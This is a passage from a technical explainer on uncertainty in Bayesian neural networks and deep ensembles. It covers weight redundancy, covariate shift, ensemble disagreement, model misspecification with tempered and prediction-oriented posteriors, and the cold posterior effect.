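Neuron m computes a weighted sum of the inputs using its incoming weights $u_m$, replaces negative results with zero (ReLU), and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight $v_m$. Rügamer assumes that the weights have a Gaussian prior and that some network of this form generated the data. The inputs also vary in every direction, which rules out the problem in the regression example.

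The order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum. Five different neurons can be ordered in 120 ways, and with unlimited data the posterior puts equal weight on all of them. The first neuron's weights therefore have five possible values, and their variance never falls to zero. All 120 networks compute the same function, so the variance of the prediction still falls to zero.

Surplus neurons add a continuous form of redundancy. Suppose the true function contains a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it contributes 4x for positive x. A wider network can replace it with two neurons, one with both weights equal to 1.2 and the other with both equal to 1.6. These contribute 1.44x and 2.56x, which add up to 4x. The sum of squared weights is 8 in both cases, so both versions have the same prior density. In general, neurons can share the contribution of one true neuron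 in any proportions $c_1, c_2, \dots$ that sum to 1, if neuron $m$ has the true neuron's weights multiplied by $\sqrt{c_m}$.

These proportions remain uncertain even with unlimited data. Rügamer shows that they follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, whose parameters all equal (p + 1)/2 for a network with p inputs. With five inputs and two neurons in the group, each neuron's share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. As the network grows wider, each surplus neuron's variance shrinks, but the uncertainty spreads across more neurons.

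Rügamer tested the theory on data generated by a network with five hidden neurons, fitting networks of 5 to 40 neurons to training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. In the five-neuron networks, predictions converged to the true function as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights stayed roughly constant. Within a single ordering of the neurons, the variance vanished, so all the remaining variance came from differences in ordering. In the wider networks, the measured shares closely followed the predicted distribution.

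The spread in the weights therefore doesn't measure how uncertain a prediction is. A weight can have a large variance because other weights compensate for it, as in Rügamer's networks, or because nothing in the training data depends on it, as with $w_2$. Varying $w_2$ has no effect on the prediction at (1, 0) but a large effect at (1, 3). To find out how uncertain a prediction is, we have to compare the networks' predictions at that input.

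Rügamer argues that predictive variance alone does not fully describe epistemic uncertainty, and that spread in the weights matters to procedures that use the weights directly. One such procedure is continual learning, which trains a network on a second task while trying to preserve what it learned on the first. A common method estimates how important each weight is to the first task and penalises changes to the important ones. In Rügamer's experiment, redundant neurons inflated these estimates about sevenfold and made the network too rigid. Correcting for the redundancy lowered the error on the second task.

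Spread in the weights is also used to check whether a sampler has run for long enough. Standard checks compare the weights from several independent runs, and can indicate a failure even when the runs have settled on the same function with the weights arranged differently. These uses are good reasons to measure spread in the weights, but they don't make it a measure of doubt about an answer.

The exact results apply only to networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior. Deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory doesn't describe.

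### Bayesian networks on corrupted images

Real images have missing directions too. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied what happens when test images vary in ways that the training images did not. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and labels unchanged. The researchers sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and is accurate if run for long enough. On large networks, it needs more computing power than most people have. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, note that in an earlier study a single sample for a 20-layer network took an hour on a cluster of 512 specialised chips.

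That 20-layer network beat ordinary training by more than 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated ones it reached 44% accuracy, against 69% for ordinary training. Ordinary training here means finding the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density (the MAP solution), which with a Gaussian prior amounts to training with weight decay.

Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller networks. They trained some on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on corrupted copies. With one choice of prior, a Bayesian convolutional network did no better than random guessing on images with added fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. Bayesian networks were competitive on digits that had been rotated, shifted, stretched or sheared. On CIFAR-10, they were the most accurate method on clean images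 but less accurate than even a single MAP network on every type of added noise. Sharpening the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference overall.

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, which means their value is zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training predictions. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior for such a weight equals its prior if the weight is independent of the other weights under the prior. The MAP solution sets the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest. Noise in the corner pixels therefore has no effect on the MAP network, but each sampled network multiplies the noisy pixel values by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

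The result also holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant across the training data, not just for black pixels. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, the constant combination has to occur within the patches the filter covers. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images in the 50 directions where the training images vary least. The Bayesian network's accuracy dropped sharply, while the MAP network's hardly changed. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. The theory also fits the pattern across corruptions, since noise tends to break constant combinations of pixels and rotation tends to preserve them.

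In linear regression, the random weights cancel in the average, so they affect the spread of the predictions but not the mean. They don't cancel in a network with ReLU neurons. For example, a neuron might have one active input, with value 3, and a weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The MAP weight is 0, so the neuron outputs 0. Its average output over sampled weights is about 1.2, because ReLU sets negative values to 0 and keeps positive ones. Averaging can therefore change the network's answer as well as reduce its confidence.

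The problem here is the prior, not Bayes' rule. The standard prior assumes that a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one, and the posterior follows from that assumption. The assumption is a poor one for digits, and the training data can't correct it.

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior, EmpCov, that builds in a better assumption. For the weights in the first layer it uses the covariance

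$$\alpha\,\Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. The prior variance is then large in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, and close to ε where they don't vary at all. If we gave $w_2$ a prior variance of 0.01 in the regression example, the 9 at (1, 3) would become 0.09. EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions and made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. It didn't help much with convolutional networks on MNIST, however, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast the Bayesian network still did worse than MAP.

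Such a prior reduces spread by assuming that unfamiliar variation is irrelevant. If $x_2$ does affect the outcome, the narrower intervals will be badly overconfident. Wang and Aitchison point out that an older proposal, Zellner's g-prior, instead allows *larger* weights in directions where the inputs vary little. They suspect the g-prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

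Wang and Aitchison's own remedy, ShiftMatch, keeps the prior unchanged and transforms the signals that a batch of corrupted test images produces in each layer, so that their means and correlations match those from training. This moves the inputs back towards the directions in which the training data determined the weights. Training is unaffected, so they could reuse the original Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the resulting Bayesian network did better than a plain deep ensemble, which EmpCov had only matched.

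But the comparison isn't quite fair, since the plain ensemble had no access to the batch of corrupted images. At the highest level of corruption, ShiftMatch improved Bayesian networks by 24.6% and ensembles by 12.4%. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, a simpler method that also uses the test batch, improved them by 21.9% and 10.6%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the corruption, and the larger gain for Bayesian networks suggests that corruption had harmed them more.

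### When the networks agree too much

Deep ensembles perform better on corrupted images because their members are roughly MAP solutions, with small weights in directions that the training data does not constrain. The members therefore tend to agree about variation absent from that data, which can make an ensemble overconfident.

For classifiers, the usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

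$$\text{disagreement} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

If two networks give yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy of their averaged prediction minus their average entropy is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both give 0.5, the difference is zero. Researchers commonly treat this difference as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives that, in classical statistics, disagreement among the networks falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The derivation requires the data to determine every parameter, at least locally, which is not the case in an overparameterised network. One might expect that adding parameters to such a network without adding data would increase disagreement, since the network could fit the same examples in more ways.

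Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found the reverse. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, and varied the layer width and the number of training images. On MNIST, wider networks disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low in large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. Monte Carlo dropout, which samples networks by randomly switching off neurons, gave broadly similar results.

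Low disagreement also made it harder to spot unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath measured how often an image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, caused more disagreement than a CIFAR-10 image. The rate fell below the 50% expected by chance for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data. It was high for large networks with a lot of data, so large size alone doesn't stop disagreement from identifying unfamiliar inputs.

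Kirsch (2024) suggests an explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. When several ensembles each average their own members' predictions, the averages converge as the ensembles grow, so disagreement between ensembles vanishes even though the members inside each one still disagree. Kirsch showed this by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into sub-ensembles. Larger sub-ensembles disagreed less with each other on SVHN images, and their disagreement slowly became worse at distinguishing SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network works like an ensemble because its layers average over many partly independent components.

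Kirsch tested the hypothesis by searching a single wide MNIST network for ten sub-networks that each fitted the training data but differed as much as possible. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges, because the search was designed to find sub-networks that differ. The sub-networks were also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the wide network they came from.

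For the random features model, there is a proof that width alone can reduce disagreement. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study regression with D random features and N training examples, where D exceeds N and the model fits every example. They show that the average over infinitely many such models equals a single infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared change in the prediction if the model became infinitely wide. If the features are Gaussian, it is

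$$\text{variance among members at } x = \frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}$$

Here h is the infinitely wide model and $\lVert h\rVert$ measures its complexity. The factor $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance at x of a Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model with a prior on functions instead of weights. Neither $\lVert h\rVert$ nor $r^2(x)$ depends on D. With 100 training examples, raising D from 201 to 1,101 features cuts the variance among members to a tenth, while the Bayesian variance $r^2(x)$ stays the same.

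With Gaussian features, the ensemble's disagreement ranks inputs in the same order as the Gaussian process variance, so it is informative even when it is far too small. Kirsch observed something similar on MNIST, where wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at detecting images of clothing. The ranking is less reliable with realistic features. In an experiment with ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process variance across the range of inputs.

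Members can also agree because they share a correct but incomplete answer. In Young's example with the hidden coin, a well-trained network should give 50% for an input from the missing region. If every member does so, disagreement is zero, and the standard measure counts all the uncertainty as chance, even though a single label would resolve it. When Young trained networks to make predictions from many such datasets, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

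Overconfident members also limit the values that the disagreement measure can take. If ten networks are all practically certain, the measure is zero when they agree and 0.325 when one predicts a different class, and it cannot fall between the two. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) states more generally that some values of epistemic uncertainty become impossible when the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is low.

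In some applications, more disagreement would have improved the predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that work on linked data, such as road sensors connected by a map. The members barely disagreed, even under covariate shift, where their errors grew and ensembling improved the log score by less than 3%. On one traffic dataset, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty got a better log score.

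Falling disagreement is not always a fault, however, because larger networks often make smaller errors. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compare the two declines. They start with the average log score of the members and subtract the best score that anyone could achieve, given how unpredictable text is. They then split this excess into two parts:

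$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{average member's excess}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{removed by averaging}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{still there after averaging}}$$

$\bar{L}$ is the members' average log score, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's log score, and E is the best possible log score. Disagreement among the members measures how much of the gap between $\bar{L}$ and E averaging removes, but not how much remains. The remaining gap includes errors that the members share.

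Both parts shrink as models grow, but the second shrinks faster. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, a tenfold increase in parameters cut the first part by about 31% and the second by about 42%. Disagreement therefore shrank but made up a growing share of the error. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on E, which is unknown.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that members disagree less if they share more of their training before splitting off. Methods that save computation by varying a single trained network are therefore likely to miss more of the error. Even members trained entirely separately can all make the same error if no network of their size can represent the true probabilities, and their disagreement won't reveal it.

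## What happens to uncertainty when no setting of the model fits the data?

When a model is misspecified, more data narrows the posterior around a setting that is still wrong.

### How a flexible network can be misspecified

A network that can fit any curve can still be misspecified. A model is correctly specified only if some setting of its parameters gives exactly the distribution that produced the data, as Jewson explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026). In regression, that distribution includes the scatter of outcomes around the curve. Training on squared error amounts to assuming that this scatter is normally distributed with the same width for every input. If the real scatter has heavier tails, or is wider for some inputs than for others, the network is misspecified even if its curve is perfect.

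The usual likelihood also multiplies the probabilities of the training examples together, which is right only if the examples are independent. A hospital dataset might contain ten nearly identical X-rays of each patient. If it contained ten exact copies of every measurement, the posterior would be as narrow as with ten times as many patients, and a 95% interval for an average would contain the true value only about 46% of the time.

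Missing inputs can also cause misspecification. Suppose a network predicts travel times without data on whether a bridge is open. The times for a given route will cluster around two values, so no single bell curve describes them.

A wrong prior differs from a misspecified model because some setting of the parameters may still be right. Jewson notes that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong likelihood generally does not. In an overparameterised network, the prior still matters in the parameter directions that the data do not constrain, so the effects of both faults can persist. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (Psaros, Meng and colleagues, 2022) lists overparameterisation and misspecification as separate sources of uncertainty in networks that model physical systems.

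### Where the posterior settles

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens to the posterior of a misspecified model as the number of observations n grows. Under certain conditions, it concentrates on the setting $\theta^*$ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p_0$ and the model's distribution $p_\theta$:

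$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_0}\left[\ln \frac{p_0(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right]$$

This divergence is the model's expected log score minus the best expected log score that anyone could achieve. The posterior therefore finds the setting with the best expected log score, which is a sensible target. The trouble is with its width. For large n the posterior is close to a bell curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the setting that gives the training data the highest probability. We can compare the posterior's covariance with how much $\hat\theta$ really varies from one dataset to another:

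$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1} \qquad\quad \text{real covariance of } \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1} D\, V^{-1}$$

V is the curvature of the divergence at $\theta^*$, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as we move away from the best setting. D is the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient for a single observation, which measures how strongly individual observations pull the estimate in different directions. Statisticians call the expression on the right the sandwich formula, because D sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. The two covariances agree when the model is correct, because D then equals V. They generally differ when the model is wrong, and the posterior's intervals can then be too narrow or too wide. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the intervals' coverage can be arbitrarily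 far from the stated level, even when the wrong model can identify the quantity of interest.

The theorem assumes that a single setting fits best and that the fit gets worse in every direction away from it. Overparameterised networks satisfy neither condition. In Rügamer's networks, for example, neurons can swap places or share out their contributions without changing the function. The fit therefore stays equally good along some directions, so V has no inverse and the formula doesn't apply to the weights. The formula describes smaller models well, and some of the failures it reveals don't depend on identifiable weights.

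### Estimating a mean with the wrong noise

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a simple model in which each observation is an unknown mean θ plus normal noise of variance 1. Suppose the prior is very wide and the n observations actually have variance $\sigma^2$. Then V is 1 and D is $\sigma^2$. The posterior variance of θ is $1/n$, but the sample average has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

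If the true variance is 4, the 95% credible interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only 67% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power $w$, changes the posterior variance to $1/(wn)$, so setting $w = 1/4$ makes it $4/n$ and restores 95% coverage.

An interval for a new observation has to allow for the noise as well. The variance of the predictive distribution is

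$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{assumed noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{wn}}_{\text{doubt about the mean}}$$

With 100 observations, the 95% intervals perform as follows:

| True variance | Power w | Coverage of the mean | Interval for a new observation | Coverage of a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 67% | ± 1.97 | 67% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 95% | ± 2.00 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 99.99% | ± 1.97 | 99.99% |
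| 0.25 | 4 | 95% | ± 1.96 | 99.99% |

Tempering corrects the interval for the mean in both cases but barely changes the interval for a new observation. When the true variance is 0.25, an interval of about ± 0.98 would be enough, so the model's interval is twice as wide as necessary. More data and a higher power can shrink only the second term of the variance, which is already tiny. The excess width comes entirely from the noise assumption, not from chance in the outcomes or doubt about the mean.

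The same thing happens in a neural network whose noise variance is fixed at 1, however many parameters it has. Each setting of the weights gives a prediction with variance 1, and averaging predictions with different means increases the variance.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that tempering has little effect on predictions in a much wider class of models. Once the posterior has concentrated, its predictions are almost the same as those of the single best-fitting setting, whatever power the likelihood is raised to. If that setting is miscalibrated because the model is wrong, the tempered predictions are miscalibrated too. In a simulation that estimated the mean of a normal distribution, they varied the power from 0.01 to 100, and the distance between the predictive distribution and the true one hardly changed.

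The power matters more in small samples. For example, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a 6% chance of showing no heads in three flips. After three tails, the best-fitting setting gives heads a probability of zero, which is the worst possible prediction. Averaging over a posterior avoids this. The proof also doesn't cover Bayesian neural networks, because its assumptions never hold for them. Powers above one often improve their predictions.

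McLatchie and colleagues discuss a proposal that applies the power twice, first to the likelihood in the posterior and then to each setting's predictive distribution. In the example above, raising a normal distribution with variance 1 to the power 4 and rescaling it gives a normal distribution with variance 0.25, so the interval for a new observation has the right width. For a classifier, raising the predicted probabilities to a power and rescaling them is temperature scaling. This is why temperature scaling can correct a kind of miscalibration that tempering the posterior leaves in place.

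### When the wrong noise spoils the curve

A simpler remedy is to estimate the noise variance from the data, but a single estimated variance can still be wrong. Suppose the variance is 4 for half of the inputs and 0.25 for the other half. The best single value is the average, 2.125, which gives 95% intervals of about ± 2.86 for every input. They contain 85% of the outcomes in the noisy half and practically all of them in the quiet half. Overall coverage is 92%, so the model looks almost calibrated, but its intervals don't distinguish the noisy inputs from the quiet ones.

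Noise that varies between inputs can also make the predicted curve badly wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data by flipping a coin for each point. On heads, x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero, while on tails both are exactly zero. They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, assuming constant noise, and the posterior also gave a weight to each degree. The true curve, y = 0, is the simplest one available and received substantial prior weight.

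With 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the posterior's average curve was still wiggly and predicted badly. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards ever more complex polynomials. The points at (0, 0) lay exactly on the true curve, so outliers were not the problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen left those points out, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

This happens because a mixture of models can behave very differently from each of its members. Many polynomials that pass close to (0, 0) and fan out elsewhere can presumably imitate noise that varies with x, which no single member of the family has. The mixture therefore gets a better log score than the best single member, even though its average curve is worse. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone who cares only about the log score. But it worsens squared error and the model's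 estimate of how large its own errors will be.

They address the problem by raising the likelihood to a power below one. They choose the power with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which measures how well the posterior after each observation predicts the next one. It tends to choose a small power when the posterior fails to concentrate. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and removed most of the damage. When the model was correct, SafeBayes performed only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

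Other ways of setting the amount of regularisation failed in related experiments. In Grünwald and van Ommen's misspecified ridge regression, a Bayesian method of the same kind as maximising the evidence regularised far too little, and cross-validation on the log score didn't work either. Clarté and colleagues obtained good calibration by maximising the evidence, but their model was nearly correct.

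These data are artificial, and having half the points lie exactly on the curve is extreme. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data. Their experiments do show that a flexible model can overfit because it assumes the wrong kind of noise, even when it can represent the correct curve.

### What one power can and cannot fix

Tempering is the simplest example of a generalised posterior. Jewson explains the idea by describing the ordinary posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions over the parameters, it minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Nothing in this description requires the model to be correct, and we can replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss $\ell$:

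$$\pi_w(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\, e^{-w\,\ell(y,\,\theta)}$$

The loss determines which parameter value the posterior concentrates around, and the power w determines how tightly. Because the log score has no upper limit, a few outliers can move the whole posterior. Losses that grow more slowly make the posterior less sensitive to outliers. But a loss has no natural scale, and doubling it leaves the best parameter unchanged while halving the posterior variance in large samples, so the analyst has to calibrate w.

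Statisticians have proposed several ways to choose the power to which the likelihood is raised, such as matching the spread of estimates from resampled data or targeting correct coverage over repeated samples. However, no single power can correct the intervals for every parameter at once. Suppose a model estimates two means and assumes noise of variance 1 for both, but the true variances are 4 and 0.25. The first mean needs a power of 1/4 and the second needs a power of 4. A compromise of 1 leaves both intervals as wrong as before. Jewson describes methods that avoid this problem by reshaping the whole posterior to match the sandwich formula. These methods correct the parameter intervals, but a wrong noise model can still make the predictions wrong.

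### Posteriors aimed at prediction

Another approach is to stop looking for a single best setting. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the order of two operations in the optimisation problem. Ordinary Bayesian inference looks for a distribution Q over the parameters with a good *average score*, whereas their method looks for one whose *averaged prediction* scores well:

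$$\text{Bayes:}\quad \min_Q \; \int \left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_\theta(x_i)\right] dQ(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})}{n}$$

$$\text{Prediction-oriented:}\quad \min_Q \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\left[\int p_\theta(x_i)\, dQ(\theta)\right] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})}{n}$$

The general version allows other proper scoring rules and a different weight on the prior. With enough data, the solution to the first problem usually puts all its weight on the best single setting, while the solution to the second does so only if no mixture of settings predicts better.

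In the example of the mean, suppose the observations come from a normal distribution with variance 4. The best mixture gives θ a variance of 3. Adding the assumed noise variance of 1 gives the correct total of 4, so the interval for a new observation is correct. But the variance of θ stays at 3 however much data we collect, so it no longer measures uncertainty about the mean.

If the true variance is 0.25, the method can't help, because it can add spread but not remove it. Every mixture of bell curves with variance 1 has a variance of at least 1, so the best available prediction is a single curve that is too wide. McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification "trivial" when averaging brings no benefit, but it can still have a large effect on the width of an interval.

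McLatchie and colleagues illustrate what the added spread represents with a classification experiment on 1,000 points scattered over a square. The label was always 0 in one quadrant, always 1 in the opposite quadrant, and a coin flip in the other two. Each setting of logistic regression gives only one straight boundary, and the ordinary posterior concentrated on a single boundary that gave overconfident predictions in the coin-flip quadrants. The prediction-oriented posterior came close to the true probabilities. An equal mixture of a vertical and a horizontal boundary can do this because the two agree where the label is fixed and make opposite predictions where it is random. The usual measure of disagreement would count this uncertainty as epistemic, even though the labels are random and more data would not make them predictable.

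One test on real data used a regression with 21 parameters to predict the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness in different colours. Redshifts have a long tail of high values, and the ordinary posterior's intervals were overconfident at levels above 90%. The prediction-oriented posterior had much better coverage and a better log score. Its calibration is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data and if some mixture of settings reproduces the true distribution.

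The method is designed to find a mixture that predicts better than any of its members, which is what caused the trouble for Grünwald and van Ommen. The two positions are compatible because their aims differ. The mixture may suit a forecaster who needs calibrated probabilities, but not a scientist who wants to know the curve.

Computation is the main practical obstacle. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple implementations are infeasible for high-dimensional problems. Standard samplers need an explicit formula for the posterior's density, and this posterior has none. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) avoid needing this formula by sampling m settings jointly and scoring their averaged prediction. The approximation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. For a large network, this would mean sampling m complete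 sets of weights at once.

Overparameterised networks probably pose a deeper problem. If a single network can give every recorded training label a probability close to 1, its training score is nearly perfect and a mixture can't improve on it. Adding spread then doesn't improve the method's training score, even if the network is badly overconfident on new inputs.

### A method for nearly noise-free data

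Misspecification is easiest to study when the data have almost no noise that could be confused with it. Scientists often train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation, such as a quantum-mechanical calculation of the energy of a group of atoms. The simulation gives practically the same answer every time, so with plenty of data nearly all the remaining error comes from the form of the fast model. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) presents a method designed for this case. It requires nearly noise-free data, a misspecified model, and far more training points than parameters.

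Swinburne and Perez start from the log score. If the assumed noise has standard deviation ε and a prediction is off by e, the penalty includes the term $e^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$. An error of 0.1 adds 50 when ε is 0.01 and 5,000 when ε is 0.001. As ε approaches zero, the penalty stays finite only if the posterior gives some weight, for every data point, to parameter settings that predict that point exactly. Swinburne and Perez call these settings the point's pointwise optimal parameter set. Under misspecification, no setting belongs to all of these sets, so the posterior has to stay wide however much data there is.

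For a linear model, the prediction is $\Theta \cdot F_i$, where $F_i$ holds the features of training point i. The method starts with the ordinary best fit $\hat\Theta$. For each training point, it then finds the setting that matches that point exactly and increases the overall loss as little as possible:

$$\Theta_i = \hat\Theta + \frac{y_i - \hat\Theta \cdot F_i}{F_i^\top A F_i}\, A F_i$$

The numerator is the best fit's error at point i. A is the inverse of the average of $F_i F_i^\top$ over the training data, apart from a small term for the prior. The method draws a box around the pointwise fits and samples uniformly from it. For example, if we fit a constant to the values 1, 2 and 6, the best fit is 3, the pointwise fits are 1, 2 and 6, and the box runs from 1 to 6. With ever more data of this kind, an ordinary posterior would shrink to 3.

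Swinburne and Perez tested the method on a model of tungsten with 1,596 parameters, using up to 129,853 training points. With about 33 training points per parameter, only 0.2% of the test points fell outside the predicted range. The average error that the method predicted was only 23% larger than the real one, so the range did not achieve this coverage just by being very wide. On an alloy of four metals, the range was wider for points with larger errors, so it was informative about individual predictions, although the method slightly underestimated the largest errors.

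The method does not carry over directly to overparameterised networks. If one setting fits every training point exactly, all the errors $y_i - \hat\Theta \cdot F_i$ are zero. Every pointwise fit then equals the best fit, so the box around them shrinks to a single point and the method estimates zero uncertainty. With noisy labels, each pointwise fit also matches the noise in its label, so one badly mislabelled example can make the box too wide. Networks also lack a formula for the pointwise fits, and Swinburne and Perez left non-linear models to future work.

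Later papers apply the method to neural networks, but only to a linear part. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues use a linear correction to predict and bound the energy errors of MACE-MPA-0, a network trained on a wide range of materials. In *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues freeze a trained network's features and refit only the final linear weights. This restores the method's conditions if the training points far outnumber those weights, but it leaves out uncertainty about the features.

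Simmons and colleagues also note that the method's uncertainty estimates can be larger than the true errors. They therefore discard parameter settings that violate known physics, such as those that would make a stable crystal fall apart. This removes spread that the training data alone could not rule out.

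## Why do Bayesian networks often predict better when their posterior is sharpened?

If the prior and the likelihood are both right, no change to the posterior can improve its predictions on average. Yet Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the posterior is more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, called this the cold posterior effect and tested several possible causes.

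The experiments used a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a text network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For the image network, the sampler made 1,500 passes through the training data. After the first 150, it saved one set of weights every 50 passes, and the final prediction was the average over the resulting 27 networks. The temperature T set how concentrated the sampled distribution was, and T = 1 gave the standard posterior.

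On images, accuracy and log score both improved significantly at temperatures below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average predicted better than both the standard posterior and a single network with ordinary training. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) improved on both tasks.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later reran the image experiment with the same code in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% and cut the log score from 0.376 to 0.282. Temperature scaling of the averaged predictions might have achieved some of the improvement in log score, but it can't change accuracy, so sharpening the posterior did more than correct the network's confidence.

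Sharpening the posterior was already common when Wenzel and colleagues studied it. They listed eight earlier papers that did so in some way, one of them because of a programming mistake, and knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

### What the temperature changes

There are two ways to apply a temperature:

$$\text{whole posterior:}\;\; \left[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T} \qquad\quad \text{likelihood only:}\;\; p(D \mid \theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta)$$

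In both, 1/T is the power on the likelihood, so T = 0.1 counts every training example ten times. As T approaches zero, sampling from the whole posterior approaches the MAP solution. (This T is unrelated to the one in temperature scaling.)

The difference between the two versions shows up in the earlier regression with two weights, where the training data contained no information about $w_2$.

| Posterior | Variance of $w_1$ | Variance of $w_2$ | Variance of the prediction at (1, 3) |
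|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0099 | 1 | 9.01 |
| Likelihood sharpened, T = 0.1 | 0.0010 | 1 | 9.00 |
| Whole posterior sharpened, T = 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Sharpening the likelihood cannot narrow the posterior over $w_2$, because no training example depends on $w_2$. Sharpening the whole posterior can, but only by narrowing the prior. A Gaussian prior with variance v, raised to the power 1/T, becomes a Gaussian with variance Tv. A cold posterior is therefore the same as a sharpened likelihood with a narrower prior. Noci, Roth and colleagues point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) that the choice between sharpening the likelihood and sharpening the whole posterior makes no practical difference to a researcher who also tries many prior variances.

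McLatchie and colleagues' result that tempering hardly affects predictions does not apply to overparameterised networks, where the posterior stays as wide as the prior along many directions in parameter space.

### One label and ten classes

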